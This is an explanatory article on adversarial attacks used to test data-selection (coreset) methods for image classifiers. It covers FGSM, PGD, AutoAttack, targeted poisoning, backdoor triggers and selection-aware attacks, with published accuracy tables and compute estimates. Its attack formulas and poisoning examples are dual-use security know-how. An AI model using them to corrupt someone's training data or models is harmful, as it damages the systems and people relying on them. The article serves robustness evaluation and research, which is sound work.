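# Choosing adversarial attacks to test training-data selection methods

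## What does it mean to attack a data-selection method?

Data selection, also called data pruning or coreset selection, is the practice of training a machine-learning model on only part of the available examples. A coreset is a small set that stands in for a large one. The usual motive is to save time, memory and energy, since training sets can hold millions of images or text snippets, many of them near-duplicates. Some methods are also meant to protect the model from bad data. Data collected at scale contains wrong labels, damaged images and sometimes material that somebody planted to change what a model learns, and a good selection method might leave these out.

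Testing that promise requires an adversarial attack, a deliberate change to data that is meant to make a model fail. An attacker can make the change before selection or only after training has ended, and can target the model's general accuracy, one particular prediction or the selection itself. Results for all these attacks are called adversarial robustness, though they measure different things.

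### From the pool to the finished model

*A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag et al., 2025) states the selection problem formally. Given a candidate pool T, the full set of labelled training examples, the task is to find a subset S, no larger than a fixed share of T, such that a model trained on S has the smallest expected error on new data from the same source. That share is called the selection ratio. At a ratio of 20 per cent, a pool of 50,000 images shrinks to 10,000.

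Nobody solves this problem directly, because comparing subsets would take a full training run for each one. Most methods therefore use a proxy model, a network that processes the pool before the final model is trained. The proxy may turn each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, so that similar images have similar vectors, or it may supply signals from its own training, such as its error on each image. A selection rule uses these vectors or signals to score the images or pick them one at a time, and the final model trains only on the resulting subset.

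The proxy and the final model can share a design. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2025) mostly used ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, for both, and trained a fresh copy from scratch on each subset. In other experiments, the subset was selected using a ResNet-50 and then used to train a network of another design. Using two models matters to an attacker because a corrupted image must be selected using the proxy before it can influence the final model. If the proxy was itself trained on the corrupted pool, the attacker has already had some influence on the scores.

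### The selection rules

Random selection gives every example the same chance of being chosen and needs no proxy. Moser and colleagues still treat it as a serious baseline on large, repetitive datasets, though it tends to fall behind when it must discard more than about 90 per cent of the pool.

Two older rules use only the examples' positions in feature space. Herding adds examples one at a time so that the average feature vector of the subset stays close to that of the whole pool. In *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding* (2012), the error after T picks shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for random draws. The k-center rule, which *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) applies to image data, chooses a fixed number of centres to minimise the largest distance from any example to its nearest centre. Solving this exactly is computationally intractable, so in practice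 a greedy version repeatedly adds the example farthest from the centres already chosen.

Three more rules select examples that are difficult for a network. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) introduced the forgetting rule, which counts how often the network classifies an example correctly and later gets it wrong, and keeps the examples with the highest counts. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduced the other two, GraNd and EL2N. GraNd is the expected length of an example's loss gradient, which is roughly how much that example would change the network's weights. EL2N is an approximation that takes less computation. It is the expected length of the error vector, found by subtracting the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the rest) from the predicted probabilities.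 Both rules keep the examples with the highest scores. Moser and colleagues write EL2N with the length squared, which doesn't change the ranking for a single network but can change it when the score is averaged over several.

Craig, from *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (2019), is a gradient-matching method. It chooses a weighted subset whose combined gradient approximates the gradient of the full pool, so that each training step on the subset resembles a step on the full pool.

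The last two rules are designed for messy data. *Moderate Coreset* proposes Moderate-DS, which measures how far each example lies from the centre of its class and keeps those whose distance is close to the median, avoiding both the most typical and the oddest. Geometric median matching, proposed by Acharya and colleagues, is herding that targets the geometric median instead of the average. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the feature vectors. An attacker who controls fewer than half the examples can move it only a limited distance, whereas one extreme value can move an average a long way.

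### Four tests under one name

Suppose the pool contains a photograph of a truck, correctly labelled "truck". What happens to it depends on which test an evaluator runs.

| Test | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows | What is limited | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked-pool test | Pixels of training images, before selection | The gradients of some trained model | Change per pixel (ε); share of the pool | Clean accuracy |
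| Purpose-built poisons | Chosen training images, sometimes their labels; test inputs too for a backdoor | Often only a proxy resembling the victim's model | Number or share of poisons; often ε as well | Attack success rate, alongside clean accuracy |
| Selection-aware attack | Training examples, before selection | The selection rule, perhaps also the proxy and the pool | Number or share of examples; sometimes ε | Share of harmful examples in the subset, then clean accuracy or attack success rate |
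| Test-time attack | Inputs to the finished model | The finished model's gradients, or only its outputs | ε per input | Robust accuracy |

In an attacked-pool test, the attacker uses an already trained classifier to find small pixel changes that would raise its error on a photograph of a truck, then applies them. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step and projected gradient descent (PGD) in several. No pixel changes by more than the perturbation budget ε, so with a small budget a person still sees a truck, and the label stays the same. The image's selection score can still change a great deal. Suppose the classifier gives the original photograph a 90 per cent probability of "truck" and 10 per cent of "ship"; the EL2N score for that one network is about 0.14. If the altered version gets 20 per cent "truck" and 80 per cent "ship", the score is about 1.13, and a rule that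 favours difficult images will now favour this one. A proxy trained on the altered images may have learnt to classify them more accurately, in which case the score rises less. The evaluator trains the final model on whatever the rule selects and reports clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly.

Acharya and colleagues ran a test of this type with both attacks. They don't report ε, the number of steps or the share of the pool that was attacked. The share is particularly important because it affects what the test measures. If one image in five is perturbed, a random subset of 10,000 will contain about 2,000 perturbed images, and a rule that filters them out should select fewer. If every image is perturbed, no rule can avoid them, and the test ranks rules by how well they choose among perturbed images, which may be worth knowing but isn't a measure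 of filtering.

FGSM and PGD perturbations are meant to fool an existing model, whereas a poison is a training example that the attacker has altered or inserted to change what a future model does. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes targeted poisoning, which aims to change the model's output on particular inputs, from untargeted poisoning, which degrades the model across the board. In a targeted attack, the attacker might want the model to classify one specific photograph of a frog as "truck". He adjusts the pixels of our truck until its feature vector is close to the frog's, while the picture still looks like a truck and keeps its truck label. If the selection rule picks this picture, the final model may learn to associate that region of feature space with trucks and so misclassify the frog. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches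 the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch, and must later be able to put the trigger on a test input.

The attacker rarely has the victim's exact network, so he crafts the poison on a proxy. Goldblum and colleagues cite benchmark results in which poisons of the frog-and-truck type proved brittle when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture and training settings. A failed poison is therefore weak evidence for a selection rule unless the same poison works on a model trained without the rule.

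Clean accuracy is nearly useless for measuring targeted attacks, because one misclassified frog in a test set of 10,000 images lowers it by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The appropriate measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model makes the prediction the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is appropriate for untargeted poisons, since the damage they do is the drop in clean accuracy itself.

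So far the attacker has ignored the selection rule. A selection-aware attacker builds the attack around it, either to get harmful examples into the subset or to push useful ones out. Our truck can fall victim without anyone touching it. The subset has a fixed size, so every planted image that outranks the truck brings it closer to the cut, and under a rule that measures distance from a class centre the attacker can shift the centre instead. (Goldblum and colleagues mention an older relative of this attack, in which the target was the choice of input features for malware detection.)

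Acharya and colleagues describe the simplest attack on any rule that relies on an average. To move the average of n feature vectors to a chosen point, an attacker needs only one example, whose vector equals n times the desired average minus the sum of all the others. If 99 numbers add up to zero, for instance, adding one entry of 500 brings the average to 5. This attack needs vectors of unlimited size, but elsewhere the same paper assumes that no feature vector is longer than some constant R. Under that assumption, replacing one image moves the average by at most 2R/n, which is negligible in a pool of 50,000. A practical attacker would need many images, or a rule that favors extreme points. Greedy k-center is such a rule because it picks the farthest point by design, so *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* includes a variant that may leave a limited number of outliers uncovered.

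The guarantee for geometric median matching bounds the distance between the subset's average feature vector and the average of the clean examples. It holds against an attacker who inspects the entire pool and replaces any share below one half with anything, which is far more freedom than an FGSM attacker has. The bound is loose, because even leaving aside a small term for numerical error, the squared distance can reach 8 times the variance of the clean data with no corruption, about 14 times with 20 per cent corruption and 72 times with 40 per cent. The theorem therefore rules out unlimited drift, but it doesn't show that the subset is accurate, and it has no direct bearing on how the final model behaves under attack.

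A test-time attack does not change the pool. The truck photograph goes through selection unmodified, and if it is selected, the final model trains on it as usual. After training, the attacker perturbs new photographs within ε so that the model misclassifies them. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Selection can affect robust accuracy only through the examples the model trains on.

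### Why success on one test need not carry over

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each class, and the border between them is the decision boundary. Clean accuracy depends on which side of the boundary each test image falls. Robust accuracy also requires that the boundary not pass within ε of the image, or at least not where the attack can find it. Researchers often loosely call a boundary smooth if it doesn't bend in close to ordinary images.

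Keeping corrupted examples out of the subset is a separate goal from choosing informative ones, and the two can conflict. Examples near the decision boundary carry the most information about where it should run, so the forgetting rule, GraNd and EL2N favour difficult images. DeepFool, another rule in the survey by Moser and colleagues, scores images with an attack. It finds the smallest perturbation that changes each image's classification and keeps the images that need the least. But corrupted images tend to look difficult too. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20 per cent of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the examples with wrong labels were the most forgotten, and every one was forgotten at least once during training. Paul and colleagues trained on 40 per cent of the same dataset and got the best results when they left out roughly the 500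 highest-scoring images, even with the original labels. With 10 per cent of the labels randomised, the best subset excluded more of the highest-scoring images.

Choosing typical examples avoids much of this trouble, but it also discards clean, unusual images along with the corrupted ones. Acharya and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and diversity. Such a rule might do well against wrong labels and crude poisons but leave the final model with little evidence about the border between trucks and ships.

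Even if a filter removed every altered image and nothing else, the final model would be the product of ordinary training on clean data, and FGSM and PGD were designed to fool such models. Conversely, a model whose decision boundary is far from almost every test image can still misclassify one particular frog, and it can still contain a backdoor, because a visible patch can change pixels by more than ε.

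## How do single-step and iterative attacks differ in strength and cost?

FGSM and PGD both use a network's gradients to attack it. A network with weights θ has a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as its prediction for image x moves away from the correct label y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each pixel were made slightly brighter. FGSM computes this gradient once, while PGD recomputes it before every step.

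### A single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM with the update

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where x′ is the altered image, ε is the perturbation budget, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by exactly ε, however steep or shallow its slope. Some papers on data selection call this the GS attack.

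The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near x. A linear function has constant slopes, so the attacker raises the loss most by changing every pixel as much as allowed in the harmful direction. Suppose a classifier with two inputs computes the score 2x₁ − x₂, where a positive score means "truck". A truck at x = (0.3, 0.2) scores 0.40. To lower the score, the attacker decreases the first input and increases the second. If each input can change by at most ε = 0.15, he reaches (0.15, 0.35), where the score is −0.05 and the classifier no longer recognises the truck. No other change within that limit lowers the score more, because the largest possible drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.15 × 3 = 0.45. FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability.

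Real images have far more than two inputs, which helps the attacker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the weights had the same average size as in the two-input example, a budget of only 0.001 would shift the score by about 4.6, ten times the shift in that example. Random noise of the same size doesn't do this, because the effects of the individual pixel changes on the score mostly cancel out.

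Goodfellow and colleagues found that one step was enough to make models of the time misclassify most images. A logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 per cent of clean images and 99 per cent of images altered by FGSM with a budget of a quarter of the full brightness range. With the same budget, a deeper network classifying all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images and was on average 97.6 per cent confident in its wrong answers. But FGSM was designed for speed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was not meant to find the smallest or most damaging perturbation.

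### Many small steps

Deep networks are only roughly linear, so a step in the right direction can overshoot. Suppose that changing a single pixel by δ raises the loss by δ − 2δ², and that ε = 0.5. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM takes the full step to δ = 0.5, where the gain is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A change of 0.25 would have raised the loss by 0.125.

PGD reduces this problem by taking smaller steps. The version that became standard is the one Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. Its update is

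xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. With a per-pixel budget, projection is just clipping. If a pixel started at brightness 100 and the budget is 8, the attacker resets anything above 108 to 108 and anything below 92 to 92. He also keeps every pixel within the range of a valid image. PGD-20 means 20 such steps. (The name speaks of descent because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

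On the curved loss above, PGD with a step size of 0.1 moves to 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3. The slope at 0.3 is negative, so the next step goes back to 0.2, and the attack then alternates between these two points. The gain at both is 0.12, close to the maximum at 0.25, but a fixed step of 0.1 never lands on that point.

The strength of an iterative attack depends on its step size as well as its number of steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against an attack that took seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a budget of 8 levels out of 255. With steps of 1 level, seven steps from the original image could have used at most 7 levels of that budget.

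An attacker can also begin from a random start, shifting each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε before running the attack. This can help if the gradient at the original image is uninformative. With restarts, the attacker repeats the whole attack from several random starts and keeps the most damaging result. Both methods search more of the allowed set, and each restart takes as much computation as the first run.

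The extra steps made the attack clearly stronger on the CIFAR-10 network, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD. The network classified 87.3 per cent of clean test images correctly, 56.1 per cent after FGSM, 50.0 per cent after PGD-7 and 45.8 per cent after PGD-20. An evaluator who stopped at FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. Beyond a certain number of steps, though, adding more lowers accuracy less and less. Another of their networks, for the handwritten digits of MNIST, kept 93.2 per cent accuracy against 40 steps. Using 100 steps with 20 restarts took fifty times the computation and lowered accuracy by about four points, to 89.3 per cent.

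Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The attack ended at many different points, but the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, but conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find them.

The gap between FGSM and PGD narrows when the perturbation budget is small or when the attacker lacks the target's own gradients. With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear for both attacks to find similar images. When Mądry and colleagues crafted perturbations on an ordinarily trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network and applied them to the robust one, accuracy was 85.6 per cent after FGSM and 86.0 per cent after PGD-7, so the additional steps did not make the attack stronger.

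That second result matters for attacked-pool tests, where the attacker may compute the perturbations on one classifier while another network, the proxy, scores the images for selection. PGD usually finds a higher loss than FGSM on the classifier it was run on, but it doesn't necessarily disturb the proxy's scores more or do more harm to a final model trained on the images. The evidence is indirect because the target had been trained to resist attacks, and perturbations may transfer differently between two ordinary networks.

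### When the gradient misleads

High accuracy under attack can mean that the network is robust or that the attack has failed. A common cause of failure is gradient masking, in which small changes can still fool the network but its gradients no longer point towards them.

Rounding can also make these attacks fail. Most attackers use the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. As p approaches 1, the gradient of this loss approaches zero, and limited numerical precision may round it to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves the pixel. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients vanished for almost every pixel. Its accuracy was 81.3 per cent on clean images and 79.7 per cent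 against an improved form of PGD that used cross-entropy, but a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.2 per cent. Dividing the network's raw output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, made PGD far more effective.

Masking can also arise from adversarial training, in which an engineer attacks each batch of training images using the network's current weights and then trains on the altered versions. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that networks trained this way with FGSM resisted white-box attacks, which use the target's own gradients, better than black-box attacks, which do not. This was an early warning sign, because white-box attackers have more information and should succeed more often against a network that is really robust.

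The most severe form of this failure is called catastrophic overfitting, a name from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), *Fast is better than free*. A network trained with FGSM becomes more robust to PGD for a while, then abruptly loses that robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one case on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero. At the same time, accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent, so testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that the network had become more robust.

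Until then FGSM had been a good stand-in for PGD, whose average loss was never more than 5 per cent higher. At the collapse, the loss became sharply curved around the images. As in the example of δ − 2δ², a full step in the direction of the initial gradient now ended at a point that did not fool the network, although other points within the budget still did.

Researchers have disagreed about the remedy. Wong and colleagues gave FGSM a random start during training, with a budget of 8/255, and accuracy against PGD rose from zero to 44 per cent. A slightly larger step raised it to 46 per cent, but a step of twice the budget returned it to zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller, which keeps it where the linear approximation is more accurate, and not because of the randomness itself. When they removed the random start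 and shortened the step to 7/255, the network did about as well (45.4 per cent, against 45.6 with the random start). With a budget of 10/255, networks trained with a random start collapsed too.

Other work also suggests that a random start only delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start postponed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that successful training depends on recovering from each collapse, and supports this with runs in which a few batches of PGD training restored robustness. Several later methods prevent the collapse, including a penalty from Andriushchenko and Flammarion that keeps the gradients around each image pointing in similar directions. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) still described the mechanism behind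 the collapse as poorly explained.

Catastrophic overfitting occurs when the engineer keeps generating new FGSM images from the changing weights. An attacked-pool test doesn't normally carry this risk because its images stay fixed throughout training. The risk does apply when someone uses data selection to speed up adversarial training and uses FGSM for the training, the evaluation or both.

### AutoAttack

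Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for each new network. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four.

The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which adjusts the step size automatically. The step starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point found so far. In the example with the curved loss, halving the step from 0.1 to 0.05 at either 0.2 or 0.3 would lead to exactly 0.25. On real networks the average improvement was modest. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.0 per cent under Auto-PGD, compared with 54.8 per cent under the best fixed-step version.

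Changing the loss can matter much more. AutoAttack's second component is Auto-PGD with a loss that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio. Logits are the network's raw output scores, one per class. The basic form of this loss is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the others, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, with the sign reversed. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so an overconfident network's large scores don't make the gradient round to zero. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that tries to push each image into nine wrong classes in turn. On one network with 93.5 per cent clean accuracy, Auto-PGD left 89.5 per cent of the test images correctly classified with cross-entropy and none with the targeted variant.

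FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) instead looks for the smallest perturbation that moves an image across the decision boundary, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within ε. This makes it useful on some networks where maximising a loss works badly. The original version takes a lot of computation because it needs gradients for every class at each iteration (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025, *Does simple trump complex?*). AutoAttack therefore considers one wrong class at a time, again for nine classes.

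The last component, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, judging them only by the network's output scores. It helps most clearly when gradients are useless. One network in the study had a discontinuous output, meaning its scores could jump after a tiny change in the input. FAB did not fool it on any additional images, and the better of the two Auto-PGD attacks left its accuracy at 32.3 per cent. Square Attack lowered it to 20.4 per cent, and the full combination to 18.5 per cent. The network's creators had reported 52.4 per cent.

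Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with published defences and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks. It was smaller for networks trained with PGD in the standard way; the robust accuracy of one by Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.0 per cent to 44.0. Ordinary PGD had therefore estimated robustness fairly well for some networks and very poorly for others, and the PGD result alone was not enough to tell which. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

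AutoAttack and plain PGD are both still in use. Brooks and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the standard benchmark for robustness, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD in much the same way.

### What the attacks cost

A convenient unit of compute is one gradient computation for one image, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. Computing a gradient to change pixels in an attack takes about as much work as computing one to change weights in training. Wong and colleagues therefore count an epoch of FGSM training as two epochs of ordinary training, one for the attack and one for the weight update.

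PGD-20 needs 20 times as many gradients as FGSM, but the difference is small compared with the training that a selection experiment requires. For a candidate pool of 50,000 images, FGSM needs 50,000 gradients and PGD-20 needs one million. Training on a subset of 20 per cent for 200 epochs takes 10,000 × 200 = 2 million gradients. Comparing nine selection methods with five random seeds each takes 45 such runs, or 90 million gradients. Attacking the pool once with PGD-20 adds about 1 per cent to that total, so saving computation is a weak reason to choose FGSM, the less thorough attack.

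The attack's compute, as a fraction of the training compute, does not depend on the pool size. If the attack takes k steps, the selection ratio is r, and the experiment trains m models for E epochs each, the fraction is k/(r × E × m). Here that is 20/(0.2 × 200 × 45), or about 1.1 per cent. It would rise to 22 per cent at a selection ratio of 1 per cent, or to 74 per cent if the models trained for only three epochs on the 20 per cent subset. A separate attack for each seed would multiply the attack's compute by five.

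The calculation assumes that the attacked network and the final models are similar in size. It also leaves out training the proxy, which takes 10 million gradients for 200 epochs on the full pool, ten times as many as PGD-20. Including these gradients would make the attack's share slightly smaller still.

Test-time attacks differ because the evaluator must run them on every finished model. The following figures assume 10,000 test images and the same 45 models.

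| Attack | Gradients per image | Gradients for 45 models | Compared with 90 million for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 450,000 | 0.5% |
| PGD-20 | 20 | 9 million | 10% |
| PGD-50 with 10 restarts | 500 | 225 million | 250% |
| AutoAttack | up to about 1,900, plus 5,000 queries without gradients | up to about 855 million, plus 2.25 billion queries | up to about 950%, plus the queries |

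The AutoAttack figure is the sum of 100 iterations of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 900 each for the targeted Auto-PGD and FAB attacks. It counts each iteration as one gradient, which is probably too low for FAB. Otherwise the figure is an upper bound, because the evaluator can skip the remaining attacks on any image that an earlier one has defeated. The first attack tends to defeat most images on ordinarily trained models, so testing them takes many fewer gradients than testing robust ones. If the first attack defeated every image, testing all 45 models would take 45 million gradients, half as many as training them.

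Adversarial training multiplies the computation further because the engineer repeats the attack on every training image in every epoch. With PGD-7, each image needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the weight update. Training one model on the 20 per cent subset then takes 16 million gradients, and training 45 models takes 720 million. With FGSM, the 45 models would take 180 million. The choice of attack largely determines the total computation in this setting, which is why researchers have put so much effort into making single-step training work. Using the same engineering shortcuts for both attacks, Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in about 12 minutes with FGSM and 69 minutes with PGD-7. The PGD-7 network was more robust, with 50.7 per cent accuracy against a strong PGD attack, compared with 46.1 per cent for the FGSM network.

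Data selection can reduce this computation, but only if it happens before the attack. In *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023) generated PGD-20 images for each batch, then updated the weights using only the half with the highest errors. Total training time fell by only 2 per cent, from 20,200 seconds to 19,771, because the selection rule discarded images after they had been generated.

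Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, selected 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images every 20 epochs and attacked only those images until the next selection. With one of their selection rules, the average epoch time fell from 416 to 121 seconds, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.1 to 41.6 per cent.

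## Does the choice of attack change the ranking when the training pool is attacked?

PGD adds so little computation to an attacked-pool test that most evaluators can run it. The choice between PGD and FGSM still matters if the two attacks would lead to different choices of selection method. In the one published comparison examined here, by Acharya and colleagues, mostly the same methods rank best and worst under both attacks, but the middle of the ranking and the size of the leader's margin differ.

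### The protocol

Acharya and colleagues based their image experiments on those of *Moderate Coreset*, and the README for that paper's code lists the steps. The first step is to train a ResNet-50 on the original images of CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. A script then perturbs the dataset with either PGD or FGSM, a selection rule picks a subset of the perturbed images, and a network is trained on that subset. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes and Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 in 200, so a selection ratio of 20 per cent leaves about 100 images per class in either dataset.

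According to the conference slides for *Geometric Median (GM) Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2025), the proxy was a ResNet-50 trained on clean images, which then scored the attacked ones. This makes the test easier than most real cases, because anyone with a clean copy of the pool would not need to select from the corrupted one. Without a clean copy, they would have to use a proxy trained on other data or on the corrupted pool itself.

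Acharya and colleagues don't report the perturbation budget or the number of PGD steps, and neither value is in the README. They describe their set-up as identical to that of *Moderate Coreset*, so they presumably used the values in its scripts. But without the budget (ε) for each attack, readers can't tell whether a difference between the PGD and FGSM results comes from the number of steps or from a difference in budget.

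The share of images attacked is also unclear. The README explains how to change the share of images that are damaged or mislabeled, but for attacks it explains only how to switch between PGD and FGSM. Every training image may have been attacked, though the README does not state this. If so, these results don't measure how well a method filters out attacked images, and the theoretical guarantee for geometric median matching doesn't apply to them.

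The results suggest that the test images were unmodified, although neither description states this explicitly. On CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 30 per cent, random selection reached 53.4 per cent accuracy with the FGSM pool and 53.6 per cent with the clean pool. Such close agreement would be surprising if the evaluators had also attacked the test images.

### The results

Acharya and colleagues compared nine methods: random selection, herding, forgetting, GraNd, EL2N, Moderate-DS, geometric median matching, optimisation-based selection and self-supervised selection. Optimisation-based selection uses influence functions to estimate how a model would change if a given example were left out. It then picks a subset that should let a model generalise almost as well as the full pool would. Self-supervised selection groups the images by features learnt without labels and keeps the images farthest from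 the centre of their group.

The accuracies on CIFAR-100, in per cent, were as follows. Each is an average over five random seeds.

| Method | Clean pool, 20% kept | PGD, 20% | FGSM, 20% | Clean pool, 30% kept | PGD, 30% | FGSM, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median matching | 55.93 | 45.41 | 49.78 | 63.08 | 51.80 | 55.50 |
| Moderate-DS | 51.83 | 43.60 | 44.69 | 57.79 | 51.66 | 53.71 |
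| Random | 50.26 | 43.23 | 44.23 | 53.61 | 52.86 | 53.44 |
| GraNd | 42.65 | 40.87 | 40.77 | 53.14 | 50.13 | 49.88 |
| Self-supervised | 44.45 | 40.53 | 40.74 | 54.63 | 49.95 | 51.23 |
| Herding | 48.39 | 40.21 | 39.92 | 50.89 | 49.62 | 50.14 |
| Optimisation-based | 42.16 | 38.29 | 41.36 | 53.19 | 46.25 | 49.10 |
| Forgetting | 35.57 | 35.90 | 37.55 | 49.83 | 47.37 | 46.88 |
| EL2N | 27.32 | 26.61 | 26.72 | 41.98 | 34.50 | 35.55 |

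Tiny ImageNet is harder, and all the accuracies are lower.

| Method | Clean pool, 20% kept | PGD, 20% | FGSM, 20% | Clean pool, 30% kept | PGD, 30% | FGSM, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median matching | 27.88 | 25.98 | 29.71 | 33.15 | 30.77 | 32.88 |
| Moderate-DS | 25.29 | 21.81 | 23.20 | 30.57 | 27.11 | 28.89 |
| Herding | 24.09 | 21.61 | 23.04 | 29.39 | 25.95 | 27.39 |
| Random | 24.02 | 20.93 | 22.43 | 29.79 | 26.60 | 26.89 |
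| GraNd | 23.56 | 20.76 | 22.56 | 29.66 | 26.34 | 27.52 |
| Forgetting | 22.37 | 20.38 | 22.06 | 28.67 | 26.12 | 27.21 |
| Optimisation-based | 13.88 | 19.26 | 21.26 | 23.75 | 24.55 | 25.88 |
| Self-supervised | 20.89 | 19.23 | 19.70 | 27.66 | 23.92 | 24.73 |
| EL2N | 19.74 | 16.67 | 19.93 | 26.58 | 22.36 | 24.65 |

PGD did slightly more damage. Accuracy was lower with the PGD pool in 32 of the 36 possible comparisons, by about 1.4 percentage points on average. Geometric median matching came first in seven of the eight attacked columns and EL2N came last in seven.

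The top rank changed only on CIFAR-100 at 30 per cent under PGD, where random selection beat geometric median matching by 52.86 to 51.80. Acharya and colleagues still print 51.80 in bold and write that their method consistently outperforms all the baselines. They also give the method's mean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet under FGSM as 29.84 per cent, but that is the mean across both attacks, and the mean for FGSM alone is 31.30. Averaging over attacks hides any effect of the choice between them.

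The choice of attack affects the size of the lead considerably. On CIFAR-100 at 20 per cent, geometric median matching was ahead of Moderate-DS by 1.8 points under PGD and 5.1 points under FGSM, so an evaluator who ran only FGSM would have reported a much clearer win than one who ran only PGD.

Acharya, Dhillon and Sanghavi (2024) claimed in an earlier paper on the method, *Geometric Median (GM) Matching for Robust Data Pruning*, that its gains grow as more of the pool is corrupted and as the engineer discards more of it. The attack results support the claim about discarding. With both attacks and on both datasets, the method did better relative to its strongest rival when 20 per cent of the pool was kept than when 30 per cent was. The results cannot test the claim about corruption, because the attacked share is unknown and there is only one set of results for each attack.

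### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's tau summarises how far two rankings agree. It considers every pair of methods and asks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders, then for n methods

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator of tau is the total number of pairs, which is 36 for nine methods. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when they are exactly reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Each pair that the two rankings order differently lowers tau by 2/36, or about 0.06.

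On CIFAR-100 at 20 per cent, the PGD ranking is geometric median matching, Moderate-DS, random, GraNd, self-supervised, herding, optimisation-based, forgetting, EL2N. Under FGSM, the optimisation-based method rises from seventh place to fourth, passing herding, self-supervised selection and GraNd, while the other methods keep their order. This reverses three pairs and leaves 33 unchanged, so tau is (33 − 3)/36 = 0.83.

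At 30 per cent, five of the 36 pairs are reversed. Random selection drops from first to third, behind geometric median matching and Moderate-DS. Self-supervised selection and herding both overtake GraNd, and the optimisation-based method overtakes forgetting. Tau is therefore (31 − 5)/36 = 0.72.

On Tiny ImageNet at 20 per cent, only two pairs of methods change order, and tau is 0.89. GraNd moves above random selection, and EL2N moves above self-supervised selection. At 30 per cent, four pairs change order, and tau is 0.78. Three of those four changes occur because random selection falls from third to sixth.

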